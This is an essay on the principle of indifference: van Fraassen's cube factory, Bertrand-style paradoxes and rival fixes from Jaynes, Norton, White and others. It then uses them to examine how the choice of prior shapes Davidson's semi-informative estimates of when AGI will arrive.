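# Van Fraassen's cube factory and the principle of indifference in arguments about AI

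## How the cube factory makes the principle of indifference contradict itself

The principle of indifference is a rule for assigning probabilities when there is little or no evidence. It gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Someone who knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors gives each door a probability of 1/3. Statisticians and philosophers call the result a prior, meaning a probability that a person assigns before taking the evidence in question into account. When the possibilities form a continuous range, people usually apply the rule by using a uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal size. People are most likely to use such priors when they have no track record to consult, as is often the case with questions about artificial intelligence. For example, there are no past arrivals of human-level AI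 from which to estimate when it will arrive.

Gottfried Leibniz stated the idea in a memorandum of 1678 and thought that metaphysics could prove it. Pierre-Simon Laplace later defined probability itself in these terms, as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all the cases about which we are equally undecided. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand published a set of geometrical problems in which this way of counting leads to several answers at once, and the rule has been in trouble ever since. (Its name is younger than the trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), John Maynard Keynes coined it in 1921, and Keynes was no friend of the principle.)

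### One factory, three answers

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a simpler example than Bertrand's problems about chords and circles in *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with edges of at most 2 cm, and a visitor who knows nothing else about it wants to know how probable it is that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. The visitor can consider the cube's edge length, the area of one face, or its volume, and in each case assume a uniform distribution over that quantity.

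| Description | All cases | Favourable cases | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Face area | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

An edge of at most 1 cm, a face area of at most 1 cm² and a volume of at most 1 cm³ all describe the same cubes, so the table gives three probabilities for one event. The rows differ only in their parameterisation, the choice of variable used to describe the possibilities.

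The clash arises because cubing a number stretches the scale unevenly. Edges from 0 to 1 cm cover 1 cm³ of the volume range, and edges from 1 to 2 cm cover the other 7. Suppose that length is uniform between 0 and 2. The chance that the volume is at most *v* is then the chance that the length is at most the cube root of *v*, which is v^(1/3)/2. Differentiating this gives the density of volume, that is, how thickly the probability lies at each point of the range:

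density of volume = v^(−2/3)/6, for *v* between 0 and 8.

A uniform distribution over volume would have a constant density of 1/8. A uniform distribution over length instead gives volume a density that is enormous near zero and falls to 1/24 at the top of the range. The lowest eighth of the volume range then holds half the probability, and the highest eighth holds about 4 per cent. Using a uniform distribution to express no opinion about length therefore means having a rather strong opinion about volume. Conversely, a uniform distribution over volume puts half the probability on edges longer than about 1.59 cm.

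Length, area and volume correspond to the first three powers of the edge length, but any positive power *n* will do, whole number or not. If the *n*th power is uniform, it runs from 0 to 2^n, the favourable part runs from 0 to 1, and the probability of a small cube is (1/2)^n. Setting *n* to the base-2 logarithm of 1/*p* therefore gives any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1. An *n* of about 0.15 makes the small cube 90 per cent probable, and an *n* of about 6.6 makes it 1 per cent probable. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a rival description for every non-zero exponent. A negative exponent gives an infinite range, which has no uniform distribution, but the positive exponents are enough to produce the contradiction.) Nobody thinks of a cube in terms of the 6.6th power of its edge, but the three answers in the table do not depend on such contrived quantities. Face area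 matters to whoever paints the cubes, and volume matters to whoever pays for the iron.

The problem also arises with a finite list of possibilities. In his course notes *Problems for Probability*, John Norton considers two coins on display. There may be no heads, one head or two heads, and if we have no reason to favour any of these, each gets a probability of 1/3. But there are also four possible sequences (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), and by the same reasoning each gets 1/4. So the probability of two heads is 1/3 or 1/4, depending on which list we use.

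Norton says 1/4 is right for coins tossed fairly and independently, but the puzzle does not mention tossing. If a collector laid the coins out, they probably show one head and one tail, so that visitors can see both sides. Most people who have met coin problems at school will choose 1/4 because the list of four is the finer one, but in many cases there is no finest list. Visible light can be divided into ever narrower bands of colour, and bands of equal width in wavelength are not of equal width in frequency. The stretch from 400 to 500 nanometres spans about 150 terahertz, while the stretch from 600 to 700 spans only about 70.

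### What van Fraassen concludes

Bertrand himself considered his problems badly posed, and most commentators have agreed. Van Fraassen thinks that anyone who gives this reply concedes defeat. If the factory problem is badly posed, nothing fixes the probability until more information comes in, but the principle was meant to "fill the gap left by missing information". If somebody first has to tell the visitor to treat length as the uniform variable, that information settles the answer and the principle contributes nothing. Van Fraassen also turns the principle's motivation against it. The principle is attractive because we think that problems that are essentially the same must have the same solution, and the three versions of the factory problem differ only in wording.

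His other objection would apply even if the principle always gave a single answer. Suppose its answer for the factory were 1/2. Whether half of the cubes really have edges under 1 cm would still depend on how someone has set up the machines. Van Fraassen argues that expecting the actual proportion to match the principle's answer in advance requires something like Leibniz's metaphysics, in which God has no reason to break a symmetry and so does not break it.

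A case in physics closely resembles the two coins. Suppose each of two particles can be in either of two states, and we want the probability that both are in the first. If the four arrangements are equally probable, the answer is 1/4, as in Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics. If the three possible numbers of particles in the first state are equally probable, the answer is 1/3, as in Bose–Einstein statistics. If two particles can never share a state, the answer is 0, as in Fermi–Dirac statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow Bose–Einstein statistics and electrons follow Fermi–Dirac statistics, while no known particles follow Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics. Physicists could not have worked this out by asking which list of cases seemed most impartial.

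Much of van Fraassen's chapter is about cases where symmetry arguments work. In one of them, five bridges link the banks and islands of a river, and after a storm each bridge has a 50 per cent chance of having washed away, independently of the others. The problem is to find the probability that a traveller can still get across. Calculating it directly is tedious. But a boatman who wants to sail through the gaps faces a maze of exactly the same shape, so he and the traveller have the same chance of success. Exactly one of them will succeed, so that chance is 1/2. The symmetry argument gives this answer only because the puzzle specifies the 50 per cent chance and the independence.

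Buffon's needle is a harder case for van Fraassen, because there the principle led to a correct prediction. Someone drops a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line are uniform and independent, it should cross a line with probability 1/π, about 0.32, and experiments agree very well. But if the needle's reach towards the line is uniform instead of its angle, the probability is 1/4. Van Fraassen accepts that there is a good reason to prefer the angle, since the answer should not depend on which way the lines run. But he argues that this reasoning starts from a model of the situation, and that choosing the model is a substantive assumption, because it settles which variables matter and what counts as an equal step in each. Once the model is in place, symmetry may leave only one admissible answer. If the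 prediction then comes true, it does so because the model fits the world.

### Is the evidence really symmetric?

The principle leads to a contradiction only when combined with two claims about the visitor's evidence: that it favours neither half of the length range, and that it favours none of the four quarters of the area range. Roger White, in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), denies that both claims can be true. Christopher Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, sets out White's argument step by step without mentioning probability.

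Two hypotheses are level if a person has no more reason to believe one than the other. Suppose that "edge at most 1 cm" is level with "edge over 1 cm", and that the four hypotheses placing the face area between 0 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 cm² are all level. "Edge at most 1 cm" is the same hypothesis as "area between 0 and 1". If two hypotheses level with a third are level with each other, then "area between 1 and 2" is level with "edge over 1 cm", which is the same hypothesis as "area between 1 and 4". That cannot be right, because the wider range includes the narrower one and more. So the visitor was wrong to regard the evidence as symmetric in both descriptions. The principle applies only to level hypotheses, so it does not contradict itself here.

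White's argument is ingenious, but it conflicts with another principle. Greg Novack points out in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* that people who like the principle of indifference tend to like this one just as much: if someone is ignorant of everything that bears on two hypotheses, their evidence supports neither more than the other. The visitor is ignorant in this way by stipulation. Yet on White's account the visitor must have more reason to believe one length hypothesis than the other, or one area hypothesis than another, and it is hard to see where that reason could come from.

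Novack also attacks the assumption that if A is level with B, and B with C, then A is level with C. In an example he credits to Branden Fitelson, police show a witness who glimpsed a getaway car a long series of colour swatches, two at a time. Neighbouring swatches look identical, so the witness never has more reason to pick one than the next. Yet swatch 1 may plainly match the car better than swatch 1,000. The example refutes the assumption as a universal rule, but it is less clear that it harms White's argument, which has only a few links, none of which depends on differences too small to see. Novack anticipates that reply and does not rest his case on the swatches.

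His own defence keeps the principle and the symmetric evidence but drops the assumption that beliefs must behave like probabilities. Suppose a stranger is thinking of two statements, P and Q, which cannot both be true but might both be false, and won't say what they are. There seems to be nothing wrong with being as confident in P as in not-P, and as confident in Q as in not-Q. But if equal confidence means a probability of 1/2, the probabilities of P and Q add up to 1, which leaves none for the possibility that both are false, even though nobody has ruled it out.

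Meacham objects that White never explains what it takes to have "no more reason" to believe one thing than another, though the whole argument depends on it. He tries three accounts. On the first, two hypotheses are equally supported when the highest confidence a rational person could ever have in each is the same. But that figure is 100 per cent for both "area between 1 and 2" and "area between 1 and 4", so the result White found absurd is no longer absurd, and the contradiction returns. On the second, they are equally supported when one ought to be equally confident in them. White's argument then works, but the principle only tells us to be equally confident where we ought to be equally confident. On the third, they are equally supported when a particular measure (a rule that says how large each part of a space of possibilities is) makes them the same size, but then somebody has to justify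 choosing that measure over its rivals. Meacham thinks that every version of the principle is inconsistent, trivial or arbitrary.

White could reply that the factory is a tricky case and that many others are easy. For example, someone who knows only that today is Monday or Tuesday should surely give each day probability 1/2. Meacham answers that a uniform distribution over the inverse of time since the beginning of the universe would favour Monday. The advantage is far too small to matter, because the universe is almost fourteen billion years old. But if we count time from Monday morning and use a uniform distribution over 1/(1 + days elapsed), Monday gets 3/4. It is disputed whether this is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it implausible that some redescription should undermine the three-door case, and suggests simply taking care not to overstate where the principle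 applies.

### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton's diagnosis goes further than White's. Norton argues that Keynes's statement of the principle conflates two ideas. The first, which is close to a platitude, is that a person with no reason to prefer either of two possibilities should treat them alike. The second is that treating them alike means giving them equal probability, and Norton traces all the paradoxes to this idea.

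Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, describes complete ignorance without requiring degrees of belief to add up like probabilities. He starts from an example of Keynes's, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain and we can't tell which. Each hypothesis gets the same degree of belief, *I*. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, we still can't tell whether the man comes from there or from France, so these two hypotheses also get equal degrees of belief. France is on both lists, so that degree is again *I*, and the British Isles get the same degree of belief as Ireland alone. Norton shows that in complete ignorance, every statement that logic alone does not settle gets the value *I*. In the cube factory, "edge at most 1 cm" and "edge over 1 cm" therefore both get *I* whether the visitor thinks in lengths, areas or volumes, which removes the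 contradiction.

But *I* is not a probability, as Norton accepts. The probabilities of exclusive hypotheses add up, so the British Isles would need *I* + *I*. That equals *I* only if *I* is zero, and then the whole list sums to zero instead of one. Norton thinks an even spread of probability is legitimate only for someone who already knows enough to say which list of cases is the right one. He replies to those who hope to find a privileged description of the factory that a sufficiently ignorant visitor would not know which description that was.

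*I* is no help to anyone who has to decide what to do. Suppose a ticket costs $3 and pays $10 if the next cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. If the probability is 1/2, the ticket is worth $5 on average and the visitor should buy it. If it is 1/4, the ticket is worth $2.50 and the visitor should not. *I* gives the visitor no number to multiply the $10 by. More evidence would not help, because Norton's state of ignorance also can't be revised by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for changing probabilities as evidence comes in. *The Material Theory of Induction*, a later book by Norton, argues that no calculus of inductive inference can start from complete neutrality and still take in new evidence in a non-trivial way. The visitor could measure a hundred cubes, find them all under 1 cm, and still have no number to compare with the ticket's price. To get one, the visitor would have to bring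 in facts about this factory, or about factories in general, that were not part of the puzzle.

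## Replies that try to single out one correct prior

Many defenders of the principle of indifference think the puzzle, properly understood, already favours one prior, so the visitor needs no extra facts about the factory. But they have to add a rule of their own to identify that prior. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) points out that standard probability theory has no rigorous version of the principle. The theory therefore provides no way to separate valid uses of the principle from invalid ones.

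### Making the unit irrelevant

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that we should apply the principle to problems rather than events, because intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally probable, but we can often see when two problems are equivalent. Two people who face equivalent problems with the same information should give the same answer. So if a problem has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on anything the problem doesn't specify. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had reasoned similarly in 1912 about lines drawn at random in a plane.

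Jaynes's main example is one of Bertrand's problems, which asks for the probability that, when a long straw is tossed so that it lies across a circle, the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2 if the straw's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if the angles at which it meets the circle are uniform, and 1/4 if the midpoint of the inner part is uniform over the circle's area. But the problem doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position. Jaynes shows that the assumption behind 1/3 could hold for at most one size of circle, and that the assumption behind 1/4 would fail for a second circle slightly to one side of the first, which leaves only 1/2. Jaynes and Charles Tyler then tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the lengths in 128 successful tosses closely fitted the prediction.

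Jaynes explains that the throwers were not skilful enough to produce any other result. Any other distribution of lengths would have to differ from one circle to the next, and people who can't be sure of hitting the circle can't arrange that. This is a good explanation, but it relies on a fact about how people throw straws. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the symmetries don't settle even this case. The same symmetries can take different mathematical forms, depending on the procedure for selecting a line, and Drory derives each of the rival answers by Jaynes's own method.

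In the cube factory, the circumstance left open is supposed to be the unit of measurement. Suppose one visitor measures edges in centimetres, and another uses a unit in which every number is *k* times larger. If the unit is irrelevant, both should use the same density *f*. But they are describing the same cubes, so the probability that the first gives to a small step at *x* must equal the probability that the second gives to a step *k* times as wide at *kx*. This requires

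*f*(*x*) = *k f*(*kx*), for every *k*.

Setting *x* = 1 gives *f*(*k*) = *f*(1)/*k*, so the density must be proportional to 1/*x*. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gets the same result for an unknown rate by imagining two observers whose watches run at different speeds. This is the log-uniform distribution, in which the probability of a range from *a* to *b* is proportional to log *b* − log *a*. Ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are therefore equally probable, so 1 to 10 is as probable as 10 to 100.

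In *Indifference*, van Fraassen acknowledges the merit of the log-uniform prior, which is uniform over a quantity's logarithm. If the factory's cubes have edges of 1 to 3 cm, this prior gives a probability of log 2/log 3, or about 0.63, that an edge is at most 2 cm. The probability that a face area is at most 4 cm², out of a range of 1 to 9 cm², is log 4/log 9, and the corresponding probability for volume is log 8/log 27. All three are equal because raising a quantity to a power multiplies its logarithm, and the multiplier cancels. Uniform distributions over edge, area and volume would have given 1/2, 3/8 and 7/26. The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz had already found that the log-uniform prior resolves an older puzzle about a liquid's density and its inverse, volume per unit of mass.

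This success is slightly odd, because a visitor who knows that the edges are between 1 and 3 cm already knows something about the scale. The visitor has to start with no idea of scale, adopt the log-uniform prior, and only then restrict it to that range.

This procedure fails in the original factory, because the edges there can be as short as you like. The ranges from 0.1 to 1 cm, from 0.01 to 0.1 cm and so on all get the same weight, and there are infinitely many of them, so the total is infinite and can't be rescaled to 1. We could assume a smallest cube, but then the answer depends on its size. If the shortest possible edge is 0.1 cm, the probability of an edge of at most 1 cm is 0.77. That probability rises to 0.91 if the shortest edge is 0.001 cm, and to 0.96 if it is the width of an iron atom.

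Peter Milne raised a more damaging objection, which van Fraassen takes up. It uses a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and the problem is to find the probability that at least 5 cc is water. Water's share of the total is between 0.1 and 0.9, and a log-uniform prior over that share gives 0.27. A log-uniform prior over wine's share gives 0.73, and one over the ratio of wine to water, which is between 1/9 and 9, gives 0.5. The contradiction returns because getting from a share *b* to the ratio (1 − *b*)/*b* involves a subtraction, and the log-uniform prior keeps its form when we take powers or inverses but not when we subtract.

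Even if 0.5 is the right answer because nothing in the puzzle distinguishes wine from water, that doesn't single out one prior. A uniform prior over water's share and a log-uniform prior over the ratio both give 0.5, but they give different answers to other questions. The probability that at least three-quarters of the liquid is water is 0.19 under the uniform prior and 0.25 under the log-uniform one.

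Jaynes conceded that it was unclear how to apply the method to the wine and water problem. He suggested that it might be overdetermined, meaning it leaves so many things open that no prior can be indifferent to all of them. In *Probability and Symmetry*, Bartha and Johns (2001) make the more modest claim that we can justify calling outcomes equally probable relative to a given class of symmetries. I think the invariance arguments establish about that much, and someone still has to choose the class of symmetries.

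### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's other proposal was to choose the prior that assumes the least. For a finite list of possibilities, entropy is a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possibilities.

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and greatest when all are equally probable. The maximum entropy rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy that agrees with what we know. If we know only the list of possibilities, this is the principle of indifference, but the rule can also use partial information. In an example from Jaynes, X-ray experiments show that impurity atoms in a crystal are moderately more likely to occupy certain sites, and the rule spreads the probability over the sites as evenly as that finding allows.

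Jaynes valued the method's failures as well. By 1900 physicists knew that it gave the wrong heat capacities for real materials, so some constraint had to be missing from their calculations. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, a foundation of quantum theory.

With a continuous quantity, the obvious move is to replace the sum with an integral. If we know only the range, the highest entropy then belongs to the uniform distribution over whichever variable we integrate over. For the original factory, the entropies in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) are:

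| Prior | Entropy over length | Entropy over volume |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in length | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Uniform in volume | 0.26 | 2.08 |

The prior with the higher entropy is the one that is uniform over whichever variable we use, length or volume. Switching from length to volume adds to each prior's entropy the average logarithm of the rate at which volume grows with length. That rate is highest for long edges, which the volume-uniform prior favours, so the switch adds 1.82 nats to its entropy and only 0.48 to that of the length-uniform prior.

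Jaynes knew about this and regarded the simple integral as the wrong formula. The right one, on this view, divides the density *p* by a background measure *m*, which represents how densely the possibilities lie along the scale:

entropy = −∫ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)] d*x*.

A change of variable now transforms *p* and *m* together, so the same prior maximizes entropy whichever variable we use. But if we know only the range, that prior is always proportional to *m*, so choosing the background measure *m* amounts to choosing the prior. Jaynes acknowledges this and uses invariance arguments to find *m*, which brings back the problems with zero and with wine and water. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) presents Bertrand's paradox as this dependence of the maximum-entropy answer on the underlying measure.

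### Looking for the basic variable

One reply is that some variables are better suited to a uniform prior than others. Jeffrey Mikkelson argues this for a mixture of wine and water in *Dissolving the Wine/Water Paradox* (2004). The ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3, and we want the probability that it is at most 2. A uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water gives 5/8, while a uniform prior over the ratio of water to wine gives 15/16. Mikkelson instead uses a uniform prior over the quantity of wine. A litre of the mixture contains between 250 and 750 ml of wine, and the ratio is at most 2 if there are no more than about 667 ml, so the probability is 5/6. A uniform prior over the quantity of water also gives 5/6. Mikkelson prefers quantities because he sees them as the primary facts, from which the ratios derive.

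This is appealing, since a drink has its ratio of wine to water because of how much of each is in it. But the answer also depends on holding the total fixed. If there is instead exactly a litre of water, and the quantity of wine is uniform between a third of a litre and three litres, we are still using quantities, but the probability is 5/8 again. With exactly a litre of wine and a varying quantity of water, it is 15/16. Mikkelson can fairly reply that the puzzle is about a given quantity of liquid, but then "use quantities" is only part of the solution. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, offers several more solutions and argues that a probability has no meaning apart from the set of possibilities it belongs to.

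Mikkelson also discusses averaging the rival priors. For the two ratios, the average is 25/32, or about 0.78, whereas the quantities give 5/6. For the cubes, the average of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 is about 0.29, but this depends on which descriptions of the cube we include. If we add the cube's diagonal and the total length of its edges, each contributes another 1/2, and the average rises to 0.375. Giving every description the same weight also applies the principle of indifference, this time to the descriptions themselves.

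Mikkelson does not apply the distinction between primary and derivative facts to the cube, and it is hard to see how it would help. Any one of length, area and volume fixes the other two. We usually define area and volume in terms of length, but that is a fact about our definitions, and a cube doesn't seem to have its volume because of its edge any more than the reverse. Quantities of wine add up when we pour them together, while ratios don't, but this test doesn't single out one of the cube's quantities because all three add up. Edges do when we lay them end to end, areas when we paint one face after another, and volumes when we melt the cubes down.

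Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes a more general rule, which is to apply the principle of indifference to the facts that explain the others. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag containing only red, blue or green marbles, and makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we apply the principle to the lamp's two states, and 1/3 if we apply it to the three colors. The second answer is plainly better, and Huemer's rule selects it because the draw explains the state of the lamp.

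Huemer then turns to a puzzle much like the cube factory. Sue's 100-mile drive took between one and two hours. The probability that it took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if the time is uniformly distributed, and 2/3 if the average speed is uniformly distributed between 50 and 100 mph. Huemer chooses 2/3, because Sue's speed caused the trip to take as long as it did. The rule concerns what explains what in the world, so it doesn't matter that we define speed in terms of time.

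But if Sue chose her speed to reach a meeting in ninety minutes, the intended duration explains the speed. Even if she didn't, the speed has earlier causes, such as engine power. At motorway speeds, the power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of the speed. If we assign a uniform prior to that power, the probability is about 0.80. Huemer advises using the most basic level we are aware of, so learning more about the engineering can change the answer.

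Huemer accepts that the rule doesn't settle every case. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, finds it unclear how the rule would apply to the cube factory, and also attacks its use to justify learning from experience, which is what Huemer designed it for. Suppose an unknown process has produced outcome A 98 times in a row. If every sequence of outcomes was equally probable at the start, the probability that the next outcome is A is still only 1/2. Huemer instead puts a uniform prior on the process's underlying chance of producing A, because that chance explains the outcomes, and this gives 99 per cent. Smithson objects that a sceptic can add another hypothesis at the same level, that the chance has been stable until now but will be zero from now on, which fits the 98 observations just as well. So even when we know which level is basic, we still have to decide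 how to divide it into hypotheses.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would deal with such hypotheses by appealing to simplicity. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each black or white, and the 100 we have seen are black. If every possible colouring is equally probable, the probability that all the ravens are black is 1 in 2^900. To avoid this, Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* suggests giving simpler hypotheses higher priors, and equal priors only to hypotheses that are equally simple and equally specific. If a gardener, a butler and a cook are the only suspects in a murder, the three hypotheses seem to meet both conditions, so each gets 1/3. The proposal is modelled on Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which treats hypotheses as computer programs that generate data and measures a hypothesis's complexity by the length of its shortest program.

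Simplicity depends on the language, though, since a contrived enough language can express any theory in a single letter. Schwarz thinks one language must be privileged but doesn't know how to define it, and says it is "completely unclear" what the proposal implies for the cube factory. The three suspects are easier because they form a finite list. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that redescribing such a list one for one only renames its members, so the problem with continuous quantities does not arise.

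Mikkelson gives another example, a vending machine that dispenses wine mixed with water, in which knowing how the machine makes the mixture settles which variable to use. If the machine pours a random quantity of wine, spread evenly between 250 and 750 ml, and tops it up with water to a litre, the probability that the ratio of wine to water is at most 2 is 5/6. If it starts with a litre of water and adds a random quantity of wine, spread evenly between a third of a litre and three litres, the probability is 5/8. Likewise, if a saw in the cube factory cuts the cubes to edge lengths spread evenly between 0 and 2 cm, half will have edges of at most 1 cm. If the factory casts each cube from a quantity of molten iron spread evenly between 0 and 8 cm³, only an eighth will.

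## Priors over when human-level AI will arrive

Someone who wants a prior for the arrival of human-level AI has no saw or furnace to inspect. It isn't even obvious whether the date depends on years of work, numbers of researchers or computing power. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to construct a prior anyway. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the founding of AI as a field. Since then this person has received only annual figures on the effort going into AI, plus the news that nobody has built AGI yet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.)

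### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Davidson starts from the rule of succession, which Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that *p* has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. A failure is more likely if *p* is small, so each failure multiplies the density at *p* by 1 − *p*. After *N* failures the density is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the average value of *p* gives the probability that the next trial succeeds:

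probability of success on the next trial = 1/(*N* + 2).

If each year is a trial, there were 64 failures between 1956 and 2020, so the probability of AGI in the following year is 1/66. The probability that the next 16 years all fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which equals 65/81. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20 per cent.

In 1956, the rule would have given an implausibly high probability of AGI arriving soon. The probability of at least one success in the first *n* trials is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), so with one-year trials, the probability of AGI within ten years was 91 per cent. With two-year trials it was 83 per cent, and with monthly trials 99 per cent. As the trials get shorter, AGI becomes practically certain to arrive at once.

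This is the same problem as the cube factory, applied to chances instead of cubes. If the monthly chance of success is *q*, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)^12. A uniform prior over the yearly chance gives a 50 per cent probability that it exceeds one half, while a uniform prior over the monthly chance gives 94 per cent.

The 20 per cent estimate for 2036 barely depends on the length of a trial. It is 19.5 per cent with two-year trials and 20.0 per cent with monthly ones. When trials are short, the probability of continued failure under the rule is the effort so far divided by the total effort by the later date, here 64/80. The estimate does depend on the starting date, rising to 43 per cent if we count from 2000 and falling to 7 per cent if we count from 1800. It also depends on what counts as effort. If a trial is one year of work by one researcher, Davidson gets 71 per cent by 2036,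 because the field was growing. For the rule to give that figure, the sixteen years after 2020 must contain about two and a half times as much research as all the years before.

### Borrowing a prior from other technologies

Davidson objects mainly that Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year, even though ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Davidson proposes choosing this first-trial probability directly. In the version Davidson mostly uses, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

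The repair also deals with the choice of trial length, provided we set the first-trial probability to match a judgement about some fixed period. Suppose we think AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the first twenty years of research. The first-trial probability is then 1/181 with yearly trials and 1/2,161 with monthly trials. Both versions give a 5.3 per cent chance of AGI in the first ten years, and a 6.2 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 if there was none by 2020. They agree because there are twelve times as many monthly trials, each starting with about a twelfth of the chance.

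Davidson bases the judgement about the fixed period on comparable cases. One set is technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/300 after allowing for the failures the list leaves out. A comparison with notable mathematical conjectures suggests 1/170, roughly the yearly rate at which mathematicians had been resolving them. A third comparison, with inventions that transformed work and society, suggests an upper limit of 1/130.

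Davidson settles on an initial yearly chance of 1/300, which gives about 4 per cent by 2036, and regards anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 as reasonable, which gives 1.5 to 9 per cent. The starting date now matters much less, since counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the central figure only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. The 64 years of failure also matter much less, lowering the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the comparisons, and Davidson calls all of these arguments "fairly weak".

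The repair therefore drops the assumption of ignorance. The person in isolation now knows how long other inventions took, much as the visitor to the factory might know how other factories make cubes. The exercise led Davidson to distrust priors that appeal to simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy, and to recommend starting from comparable cases wherever possible.

### Years, researchers or compute

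In an appendix to the report, Davidson considers the objection that the model divides time and computing power into discrete trials, although both are continuous. Davidson agrees that a continuous model would be cleaner, but the calculations already use very fine steps (0.01 per cent increases in research, for example), and making them finer does not change the results. This is a good answer about the size of the steps, but it leaves open what they should measure, and the central estimates differ by a factor of nearly four depending on that choice.

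| One trial | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years to date | 8% |
| A 1% increase in the most compute used to develop one AI system | 15% |

The research figure is higher than the calendar figure because AI research was growing unusually fast. Davidson sets the two measures to agree for a field that grows at 4.3 per cent a year, the long-run average for American research. AI research was growing at about 11 per cent, so each year contained roughly two and a half times as many trials as in such a field. Compute, which Davidson measures as the number of elementary arithmetical operations, was growing even faster.

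We could count researcher-years or operations one by one instead of counting percentage increases, and the choice can greatly affect when we expect AGI. Suppose AGI needs somewhere between 1 and 1,000,000 units of compute, and the amount available starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every five years. AGI will then arrive within thirty years, but the probability of each arrival date depends on whether the prior gives equal weight to each unit or to each equal percentage increase.

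| Years from now | Compute available | AGI by then, uniform prior over compute | AGI by then, log-uniform prior over compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.001% | 17% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 25 | 100,000 | 10% | 83% |
| 30 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The uniform prior puts 90 per cent of the probability on the last five years. The log-uniform prior gives every tenfold increase the same probability, which puts 1/6 on each five-year period, so here it is equivalent to a uniform prior over dates. The two priors still differ widely after fifteen years without AGI, when the probability that it arrives in the next five is 0.9 per cent on the first and 33 per cent on the second.

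Davidson rejects the assumption that equal absolute increases in research are equally likely to produce AGI. It would concentrate nearly all the probability in one or two factors of ten, and in a period of about twenty years, which seems far too confident for someone who doesn't know even roughly how much effort AGI will take. An argument from economics also favours using percentage increases instead. In a standard model of research, the level of technology grows as a power of the total research done, so each 1 per cent increase in research raises technology by a fixed percentage. If each 1 per cent improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, then so is each 1 per cent increase in research. For the same reason, a log-uniform prior over a cube's edge length is also log-uniform over its volume. The argument depends on the assumption about technology, and Davidson acknowledges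 that one could instead suppose that equal absolute improvements in technology are equally likely to produce AGI. He rejects this because major breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1 per cent of progress.

The choice of prior matters more with Davidson's own figures for compute than in the invented case. One of the calculations behind the 15 per cent uses a log-uniform prior from 10^21 operations, about what it takes to run a human brain for two weeks, to 10^41, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. Davidson puts 80 per cent of the probability in this range, or 4 per cent on each factor of ten. The largest systems of 2020 had already passed 2.7 of the 20 factors, and Davidson expected them to pass another 3.3 to 6.3 by 2036, which gives a probability of 15 to 28 per cent. A uniform prior over the same range would give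 a probability of less than one in a hundred billion.

To reach a single figure, Davidson gives calendar years, researcher-years and compute a weight of 30 per cent each, and gives the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The result is an 8 per cent probability of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1 and 18 per cent. Davidson says the weights were set "using intuition", and choosing them raises the same difficulty as averaging the rival priors for the cube. Evidence can shift the weights, but only slightly. A version of the model that predicted AGI by 2020 loses weight when AGI doesn't appear, but if the calendar-year and researcher-year versions start with equal weight, 64 years without AGI lowers the researcher-year version's weight only from 50 to 44 per cent.

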